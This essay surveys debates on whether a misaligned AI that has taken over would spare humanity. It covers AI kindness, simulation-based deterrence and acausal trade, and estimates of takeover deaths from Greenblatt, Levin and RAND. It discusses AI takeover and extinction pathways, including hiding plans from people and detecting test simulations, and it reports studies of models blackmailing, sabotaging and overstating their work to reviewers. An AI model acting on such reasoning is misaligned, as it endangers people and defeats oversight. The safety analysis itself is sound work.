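If people can't hold a superhuman AI to a bargain, their survival may depend on whether it wants them alive for its own reasons. Even a weak wish might be enough, since sparing people would take very little of what the AI could own. Christiano and Soares have argued at length about how likely such a wish is. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects their exchange on the online forum LessWrong, where others continued it.

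### Christiano's case for a little kindness

By "kindness", Christiano means caring whether weak creatures that already exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources this way, and a millionth is already a million times the trillionth he has in mind for an AI. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that people would also spend more than a trillionth on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

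Christiano expects minds produced by a messy process, such as evolution or AI training, to have a great many loosely related preferences, any of which might favour people. Suppose an AI has 1,000 preferences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of including a wish to keep people alive. If the preferences are independent, the chance that at least one includes this wish is 63%. If they all derive from a single goal, so that either all include it or none does, the chance is 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on whether an AI's preferences are really so varied. There would also be little pressure in training to remove a preference that used only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

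Yudkowsky thinks human kindness arose from a series of accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining themselves in the same position. *Niceness is unnatural* similarly argues that human kindness has many details that would differ in a very different mind. Christiano replies that if ten separate causes made humans kinder, kindness looks fairly common, because another kind of mind would probably lack some of those causes and have others. AI systems learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

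Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often reduced the AI's reward in training, the AI would eventually lose it. He could accept a 50% or somewhat lower chance that an AI would be slightly kind, but not a chance close to zero.

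Humans may be a poor example of kindness, though. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal rights. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI might treat people better than people treat farm animals, because those animals suffer for being useful and a superintelligence would have no use for people. The essay compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people probably wouldn't allow to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort or resources. A commenter replied that humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species gives little reason for confidence. In many of those cases, however, people wanted the land, so the record mostly shows how they behave when kindness would mean giving up something valuable.

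### Why a little may be as hard as a lot

Soares agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. But he thinks getting an AI to care even that much is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if the caring has to last once the AI is extremely capable and has thought its values through. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compares the task to building a computer that usually runs the old operating system DOS but runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

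The comparison shows that a weak preference has to be specified in as much detail as a strong one, but it doesn't show that developers have to supply that detail by hand. A language model has already learned a detailed idea of what people want by training on their writing. Making the AI act on that idea, and keep acting on it, remains difficult.

An AI's care for people can also go wrong in many ways. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine several examples, as illustrations rather than predictions. One AI grants every wish without safeguards until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. Another holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third decides that all animals count almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

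Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates the precision required. Someone who wanted to help a group of creatures would normally try something else if they found that the creatures hated the proposed help. An AI likewise wouldn't need a theory of humanity's ideal future to notice that people don't want to die. Soares answers that people might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. That gives more reason to fear what people would become than to expect them to die. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep existing people and "warp" them rather than kill them, though he was unsure what he would eventually conclude.

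Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that an AI's kindness would survive long reflection. He compares such kindness to people's past concern for gods and for spirits thought to make crops grow. People today don't feel it is harsh to give them nothing, because they no longer think in such terms, and an AI might come to regard "what humans want" as a similar confusion. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that most humans, however long they reflected, would probably still want to preserve existing people who wished to live. Even if he is right about humans, an AI might start from different values and reason differently.

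A commenter on Redwood Research's notes sees about a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because it cared about them. The commenter argues that developers skilled enough to instil such a motive would probably have prevented the takeover too. Redwood thinks some small motive to spare people is about 85% likely, counting motives from outside sources such as trade. The commenter's argument is strong if making an AI care about people takes skilful alignment work, but much weaker if an AI can come to care as a by-product of imitating humans.

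### Replacing people with something the AI prefers

An AI that liked having people around might like something similar to people even more. Soares expects an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" to build an optimised facsimile of them, and he counts that as killing people. He points out that conservationists might also change nature if they could, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. Habryka suggests that a language model's ideal human might be a mind much better than any real person at producing internet text.

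An AI that wants the world to contain beings with certain qualities could replace people with improved versions, but one that cares about particular people would not accept a better copy as a substitute. One participant in the discussion noted that most people, even with godlike power, wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them to suit their own taste, but doubted that an AI would care about people in this way, because human cultures have shaped friendship far more thoroughly than developers can shape an AI's values.

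A commenter on Soares's essay proposed another motive that would rule out replacement. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI would have no motive to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone and unchanged. They might get only a tiny part of the universe and no chance to expand.

### From caring slightly to spending slightly

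Even an AI that cares about actual people might spend nothing on them. Suppose it values each unit of energy spent on people 99% as much as a unit spent on its main goal. If neither use becomes less valuable as the AI does more of it, the AI will spend every unit on its main goal and people will get nothing. Soares says he might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish in a way that fitted better with his other values.

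People usually divide their money among many aims because each purchase of the same kind adds less than the last. An AI might do so too. Let *x* be the share of its resources that it spends on people and *w* the weight that it gives them, and suppose that its satisfaction from each aim grows with the logarithm of what it spends. The AI then chooses *x* to maximise

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

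The best choice is *x* = *w*, so an AI that gave people a weight of one billionth would spend one billionth of its resources on them, however rich it became.

The commenter who gave the 1% estimate describes an AI between these extremes. It loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it leaves to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up the Sun to keep them alive, but it wouldn't give them any more stars than they needed to survive.

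Delay is a bigger obstacle. By Ord's figures, an AI that wanted the whole reachable universe would lose the output of about 1.7 billion Suns by starting a month late. If each Sun is worth 1,000 points, that is 1.7 trillion points, about 200 times what it would lose by killing everyone. The table shows the longest delay each kind of AI would accept.

| How the AI values people | Would it leave Earth its sunlight? | Longest delay it would accept |
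|---|---|---|
| Gives them up to a billionth of its resources | Yes | 5 years |
| Gives them up to a trillionth | Yes | Just under 2 days |
| 1 point per life, 1,000 per star | Yes | About 3.5 hours |
| Always chooses the best use, and people are second best | No | None |

A delay of 3.5 hours amounts to working half a percent more slowly for a month, which might be enough to build shelters if the AI's industry were already enormous. Christiano similarly thinks that at a trillionth it matters whether the AI would only store people's brain states, but at a billionth he doesn't think people would have to die at all.

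The case for survival is therefore stronger if the AI has many aims with diminishing returns, or if it consists of many systems, some of which control a share of the resources. It is weakest if the AI judges every use of matter by a single standard. Competition could also remove small preferences over time. A participant in the discussion argued that the AIs best at seizing resources and building successors like themselves would multiply until little concern for people remained. Another replied that a patient AI could compete just as hard and act on its kindness later. But people might die before it did, because they would need help before industrial heat became deadly.

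### Small preferences that harm people

If tiny preferences can decide whether people live, tiny preferences against people matter as much as tiny preferences in their favour. Christiano says an AI might want to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre, or might "just not like humans very much". Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI that picked up preferences from everything it read would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak of fondly. Training supplies some of that bias, since developers reward helpfulness and penalise cruelty.

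Redwood Research guesses that active motives to kill people or do something equivalent to them add an 8% chance of many deaths after a takeover and a 4% chance of extinction. People feature so heavily in training that an AI might end up with odd, specific wishes about them. Redwood thinks this is unlikely to matter much, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. But the same reasoning counts against a specific wish to keep those people alive. A hostile motive also doesn't have to last as long as a kind one, because an AI has to kill people only once but would have to keep them alive indefinitely.

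### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Several participants attributed the disagreement to different views of how an AI would be misaligned. An AI may keep some concern for people if it learns a distorted version of what its developers wanted, but it may have none if it has an unrelated goal and behaves well in training only to get through it. Recent experiments on language models are relevant because they test whether values taught in one setting appear in another.

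Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove the blackmail and sabotage that Anthropic had found in its earlier tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

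The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model improved by the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, although the AI in these conversations never had to act for itself. The model also did better in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

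OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. They then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and code. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in ordinary conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad choices did better. The researchers left out the usual safety training and used only one collection of documents, so other methods might work better.

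Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may be part of the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing the values their developers intended, followed by examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they received first. Bad habits may spread too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that ask for softer reviews of their own work and persuade reviewers that they have achieved things they haven't. It tentatively attributes the soft reviews to a general tendency to play down problems.

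These results are strong evidence that training can sometimes instil values that reach beyond its own examples, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would behave after taking over. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most tests to showing a fork-recognition system a new fork of a familiar design. Going from chatbot to running the world is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is to ensure that they carry over safely.

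The tests also don't measure whether an AI cares about people slightly. An AI might blackmail people whenever that served its goals, yet still value them at a billionth of everything else. Another might never blackmail anyone but let people die once it had nothing to gain from good behaviour. Developers could look for faint preferences by offering a model choices in which it can help people without giving anything up, but its answers wouldn't show what it would want after long reflection.

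An AI that improved itself continuously would also put its successors through many more rounds of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning influenced the model's behaviour more than the documents did.

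## Could distant civilisations or possible simulators give an AI a reason to spare people?

An AI that didn't care about people or need them might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. Nobody on Earth could reward a superhuman AI that had already won, but it might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also suspect that its world was a simulation, run by someone more powerful to test how it treated the people in it.

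### A test the AI can't rule out

This suspicion would come more naturally to an AI than to a person. Developers already test AI systems in invented scenarios, such as the fictional emails in Anthropic's blackmail test, and models sometimes identify them as invented. An AI that had just taken over the world could reasonably wonder whether the takeover was another invented scenario.

Bostrom gave a more general reason for suspicion in 2003. If advanced civilisations ran huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds with experiences like ours would be simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, he explains that this argument shows only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. Harris says in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*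 that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could use the same doubt to deter a hostile AI they have no power over. His blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) includes several posts on deterring such an AI. People would promise that if they ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would recreate the hostile AI they might have built instead and show it exactly what the real one would have seen. If the copy attacked people, the friendly AI would shut it down. A real hostile AI that knew about the promise couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

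In Nelson's example, the hostile AI expects a reward of 1 if it takes over without regard for people, 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable freedom, and 0 if the friendly AI shuts it down. It should therefore leave people their freedom if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is above one in a thousand. Nelson admitted that any human would "brush this off as an idiotic argument", but wondered whether an AI might accept it. The philosopher Adam Elga had argued in 2004 that a rational human villain, Dr Evil, should surrender if he might be a duplicate who would face torture for refusing, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

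Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discussed the idea in 2014 under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests its kindness to humans, with an unknown number of other simulations outside that one. If so, passing a test would not prove to the AI that it had reached the real world.

### Ten planets for one

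Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned the idea into a detailed proposal. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and then spreads through space, he wants it to spend a small part of its wealth as follows:

1. It runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI. They are good enough to fool a young AI that is only just capable of taking over its world.
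2. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.
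4. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code, the simulators stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

The AI has to rewrite its code early, while it still doubts that its world is real. Those doubts would fade as it spread through space, since simulators would have little reason to simulate so much. By then, it would already have made itself unable to harm people.

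Suppose the AI values all planets equally and would give up one planet by leaving Earth alone. Its gains and losses are then:

| | The world is real | The world is a test |
|---|---|---|
| AI spares Earth | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets |
| AI takes Earth | Loses nothing | Gains nothing |

If *p* is the chance that the world is a test, the AI gains an average of 10*p* planets by sparing Earth and loses an average of 1 − *p*. It should spare Earth if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/11, or about 9%.

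But not every simulator would reward mercy. If the AI accepted Bostrom's 20% and the reward were 10 planets, sparing Earth would benefit it only if more than 40% of possible simulators rewarded mercy. At 40%, its expected reward would be 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 planets, the same as its expected loss in the real world. With a reward of 1,000 planets, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Matolcsi thinks that humanity's successful descendants would have at least as much reason to simulate this moment as misaligned AIs would. But he accepts that an AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that it ignored them all.

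### Soares's objections

Soares had already written an essay against such hopes. One of his points was that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence into believing they were simulating it, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation they could run. The AI could check by solving a problem that needs that power.

Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators are far more advanced, and they only have to fool an AI that has not yet had time to improve itself much. If a simulation in software wasn't convincing enough, they could use real planets under a sky of fake stars and let life evolve there until it built AI. They could also tamper with the AI's senses or thoughts. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes simulators who edit minds so that they reach false conclusions about logic without noticing. An AI that took this possibility seriously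 couldn't trust even its own proof that friendly simulators were too rare to matter. It would also have less reason to trust its guess about what the simulators wanted.

The more serious problem is that civilisations that solve alignment may be rare. Soares points out that a 20% chance of solving alignment doesn't mean that 20% of civilisations like ours solve it. If an engineer gives an untried bridge design a 20% chance of working and builds a thousand copies, probably almost all will stand or almost all will fall. Likewise, alignment may be so hard that if people fail here, they fail in almost every version of history.

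Soares puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If people who failed would have needed 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. He reckons the winners would then have to trade away their whole universe to secure a single star for the losers.

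Matolcsi replies that the winners don't have to share our recent history. They could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea, and they could offer more if success was rare. He also thinks chance plays a larger part than Soares allows, because tiny events affect who is born and who falls ill. A commenter gave the example of a safety researcher who lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion. If one random event decided whether he would be born, that event alone would change the odds by far more than one part in 4 × 10²².

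Soares accepted that if history had gone differently fifty years ago, it could very likely have led to success. But he argued that the further back a branch split off, the more failed civilisations its people would have to rescue, and the less they would care about ours in particular.

How rare is too rare depends on what the AI loses by sparing people. Ten planets would not compensate an AI for a month's delay, which by Ord's figures would put a quarter of a galaxy out of its reach. Matolcsi would therefore pay such an AI more, and expects that enough people would contribute to raise a ten-millionth of the winners' resources. Dividing the AI's loss by that budget gives the lowest success rate at which the winners could afford to pay:

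| What the AI loses by sparing people | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| One star, if 10²⁰ are within reach | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One month | 1 in 6,000 |
| One year | 1 in 500 |

The proposal can therefore work even at very poor odds if the AI only has to give up a planet or a star, but it is much weaker at those odds if the AI has to wait.

Soares also doubted that the winners would know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the winners would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts. This objection is weak against simulations because the simulators can observe the AI they are testing and let it use its ten planets as it likes. Matolcsi argues that even without a direct test, the winners could estimate how often each goal arises and divide what they offer accordingly.

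Finally, the winners might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, which would make sharing a bad deal. Matolcsi answers that not everyone in the civilisation has to agree. A few people who remembered fearing for their families could provide the resources, and he intends to do so himself.

A commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the money. Another commenter pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep such promises, and might put the chance at 50%. In the ten-planet example, that would raise the threshold from 1/11 to 1/6.

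Other commenters noted that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to convince its earlier self that ruthlessness was safe. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to commit more resources to this than humanity would. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally would never give up more than it gained.

### Trading with someone you can never meet

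Matolcsi considers his plan a form of "acausal trade", in which two parties who can't observe or affect each other each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, people in a world where alignment succeeded might make paperclips, and a paperclip-making AI in a world where alignment failed might spare the people there in return.

An AI that valued the total number of paperclips across all worlds wouldn't care how many simulations the winners ran. It would value one test that gave it ten million planets as much as a million tests that gave it ten each. Soares concluded that the simulations make no real difference. Matolcsi agrees for this kind of AI, but would still run many simulations in case the AI bases its decision on how likely it is to be in one.

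Whether an AI would make an acausal trade depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, compare two such rules. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best distribution of outcomes, given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed everything outside the agent's control.

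The two rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts the player will leave the $1,000 behind. If its predictions are 99% accurate, people who take only the second box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the player can no longer change what is inside them.

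Sparing people as part of an acausal trade resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An AI that followed causal decision theory would refuse the trade, since nothing it did could affect another world. An AI that followed evidential decision theory might accept if sparing people was good evidence that the other side would do its part.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a third rule, functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of that choice. They judge a rule by how well its followers do. *On Functional Decision Theory* disputes this standard, because a predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding irrationality. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents that follow such a rule won't necessarily gain more resources than their rivals, so we can't assume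 that a powerful AI would adopt one.

Even an AI that followed functional decision theory would spare people only if it had to do so to get what the winners offered, not out of compassion. If the winners were going to hand that over anyway, the AI would accept it and take Earth as well.

The simulation version of the argument works with a wider range of decision theories. An AI that followed causal decision theory could still spare Earth if it thought it might be in a test, because in a test, sparing Earth would cause the simulators to reward it.

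Christiano thinks sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even speculative arguments for cooperation matter. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he mentions evidential cooperation, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. Soares answered that this had always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him.

### Aliens the AI might actually meet

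Soares finds it more plausible that an AI would record people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the recordings. This would be an ordinary trade that didn't require simulations or predictions about other worlds.

The AI might have to wait a long time for a buyer. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have reached Earth. If they and the AI both spread at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. Storing recordings for that long would be much easier than keeping a population alive, so the prospect of a sale gives the AI only a weak reason to leave anyone alive on Earth. Buyers might also want humans for purposes that humans would hate.

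After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew one of his objections. He had argued that simulators couldn't direct their rewards to AIs that really existed, because they could imagine far more doomed civilisations than there had ever been. He came to accept that they could wait until a real species nearby was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. But he pointed out that they could then just approach the AI openly and offer it a star in exchange for the species.

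Soares still expects many buyers would act on a whim rather than because they had agreed to rescue one another. Matolcsi would also run simulations, because they might protect people from an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach.

### Which AIs would it work on?

An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish a limited task, would be easier to influence than one that wants every planet. It would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, so even a small chance of being in a simulated test could sway it. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to do more than spare people. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared humanity's goals. If it only spared people, they would toss a coin to decide whether it survived. If it harmed people unnecessarily, its chance of survival would be at most 25%.

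The simulators would have nothing to offer an AI with certain other goals. It might care only about the Earth it already has, or want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets to do it on. Nelson adds that its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or that it might refuse on principle to be influenced by rewards or punishments. Its developers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. It might also kill everyone before it occurred to it that it could be in a simulation.

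Matolcsi's own version relies on a threat to shut the AI down, but an AI might ignore all threats as a matter of policy, because giving in to one would encourage others. He tries to avoid this problem by making sure that every simulated AI ends up glad to have existed, even those that fail the test.

Matolcsi's reward would do little to prevent killing during the takeover. He would reduce the reward of ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed. If an AI thought there was a 50% chance that it was in a test, killing half of humanity would lower its expected reward by 2.5 planets. But if the killing raised its chance of victory by even one in a trillion, and victory in the real world would bring it 10²⁰ stars, it would gain 50 million stars on average.

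## How likely are people to survive a takeover?

A misaligned AI might have reasons to kill people and reasons to spare them, and a few researchers have tried to combine these into one estimate. Their figures are all judgements, because nobody has ever observed an AI takeover. The most detailed estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's 2025 notes on takeover deaths. He guesses that if misaligned AI took over, there would be a 25% chance of the takeover causing human extinction within 300 years, and that on average about 50% of the people now alive would die. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

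### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people, either out of its own concern or for outside rewards. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because of impatience, rivalry or neglect. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

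He also sees a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, which he defines as above one part in a thousand. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the overall chance of failure from 20% to 15%. Multiplying the 85% chance that the AI has some motive to spare people by the 85% chance that it doesn't fail gives a 72% chance that people have enough protection, and a 28% chance that they don't. Because some AIs might not want to expand rapidly, he settles on a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15% chance that everyone dies, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone.

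He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people, or do something equivalent | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | No figure, but it kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%, which he gives as around 50%.

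Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending largely on how powerful the AI is, so this average doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

### Changing one input at a time

To see which of these guesses matters most, suppose that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare people, and that the three causes of extinction are independent. The chance that humanity survives is then 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 78%, so the chance of extinction is 22%, slightly below Greenblatt's rounded figure. Each row of the table changes one input, and the table assumes that 35% of people die on average even if humanity survives.

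| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Extinction from active hostility: 12% instead of 4% | 29% | 54% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself: 15% instead of 5% | 31% | 55% |
| Some motive to spare people: 50% instead of 85% | 54% | 70% |
| Some motive to spare people: 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Some motive to spare people: 10% | 91% | 94% |

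The last two rows use the estimate of a commenter who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter gave about 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. Using this estimate roughly quadruples the chance of extinction, while tripling either of the other risks adds less than ten percentage points.

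In Redwood Research's discussion thread, Greenblatt later estimated the two motives separately. He gave a 35% chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI was interested in trading with distant civilisations and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84%. But he agreed that they are linked, since evidence that humans wouldn't bother to rescue other humans would count against both. The combined chance could then be as low as 75%, or lower if the AI had no interest in such trades.

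He had also become somewhat more pessimistic. He now put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at 35%, and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. If the 25% also refers only to industrial expansion, the chance of extinction in the first row of the table rises from 22% to 32%.

Another commenter thought Greenblatt had the 20% backwards, because a small motive would usually be outweighed by a slightly stronger one. If small motives failed half the time and everyone died in those cases, the chance of extinction would be 61%. Greenblatt replied that he counts an AI as slightly caring only if it would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. This definition resolves the objection but makes the 85% harder to justify, because many AIs with a mild preference for human survival wouldn't meet it.

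Others questioned Greenblatt's figures for the takeover itself. One participant argued that an AI would gain from killing nearly everyone unless it was strong enough to ignore humanity, and that only a single AI that became powerful extremely fast could be that strong. Greenblatt, who considers such a sudden rise unlikely, answered that an AI could build up control gradually and that killing people early would provoke stronger resistance. He also noted that human coups usually kill few people. But coup leaders normally want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

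### Christiano, Soares and newer estimates

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says a takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. This figure is similar to Greenblatt's, but it is the probability that billions die, whereas Greenblatt's is an average share of people killed.

They also disagree about the causes. Christiano ranks war between powerful AI systems first, and also lists takeovers by weak AI and preferences such as impatience or dislike of humans. He considers all three more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all killing them incidentally while taking their resources. Part of the difference from Greenblatt is in classification, since Greenblatt counts races and impatience under industrial expansion.

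Yudkowsky and Soares think death is close to certain. Soares wrote in the same discussion that every plausible future he saw for humanity passed through something he would "count pretty squarely as 'death'". He allowed that aliens might restore people afterwards, or that a few minds might live on in a computer made from an asteroid. He thought people were unlikely to just carry on in the solar system with limited technology. Greenblatt's calculation also makes extinction almost certain if the chance of any motive to spare people is set near zero, so most of the gap between him and Soares comes from that one input.

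A 2026 estimate by Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, rejects the idea that a takeover might kill about half of humanity. Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, is:

- 63% that AI kills less than 1% of people
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%
- 29% that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

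He argues that people would fight desperately if industry were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, so they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks human defences would work well until they suddenly failed, as hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds. Few levels of power and hostility would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity and then stop. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate share. The comparison is imperfect because passengers are all in the same crash, whereas people are spread across the world.

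Levin says a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. His percentages give this result if only the last two cases (8% and 29%) are takeovers and the middle case kills half of humanity, since (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%. But this calculation excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If takeovers that kill no one made up 13 of the first case's 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33 / 50 = 66%.

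The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In a comment on Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he estimated that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance of humans still existing after 2100 would be more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. His estimate covers a much shorter period than Greenblatt's 300 years. It also includes cases where people lose power without a violent takeover, and he expects people to feel fairly comfortable with most kinds of disempowerment.

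Public figures usually estimate the overall chance that AI causes extinction, which also depends on how likely a takeover is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, a 10% chance of extinction through takeover requires a 40% chance of takeover. Christiano once estimated the chance of AI takeover at 22%, according to Longterm Wiki. Combined with his 50% estimate that a takeover would kill billions, that implies about an 11% chance of a takeover that does so. Estimates of "doom" are harder to compare because some people include disempowerment. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not include it.

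### RAND's study of extinction

All these estimates assume that an AI could kill everyone if it had a reason to. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by studying how AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They didn't try to estimate a probability.

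They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would have to do four things:

1. Adopt human extinction as an objective.
2. Gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. Persuade people to help, and hide its plans for long enough to succeed.
4. Keep running without people to maintain it.

The fourth requirement matters because killing most people wouldn't be enough to cause extinction. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and if 99.99% of eight billion people died, 800,000 would still be alive. The AI would have to keep searching for isolated communities after the society that supplied its electricity and spare parts had collapsed. Even if the AI stopped, survivors might still be in danger, because the RAND report warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next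 natural catastrophe (cited in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

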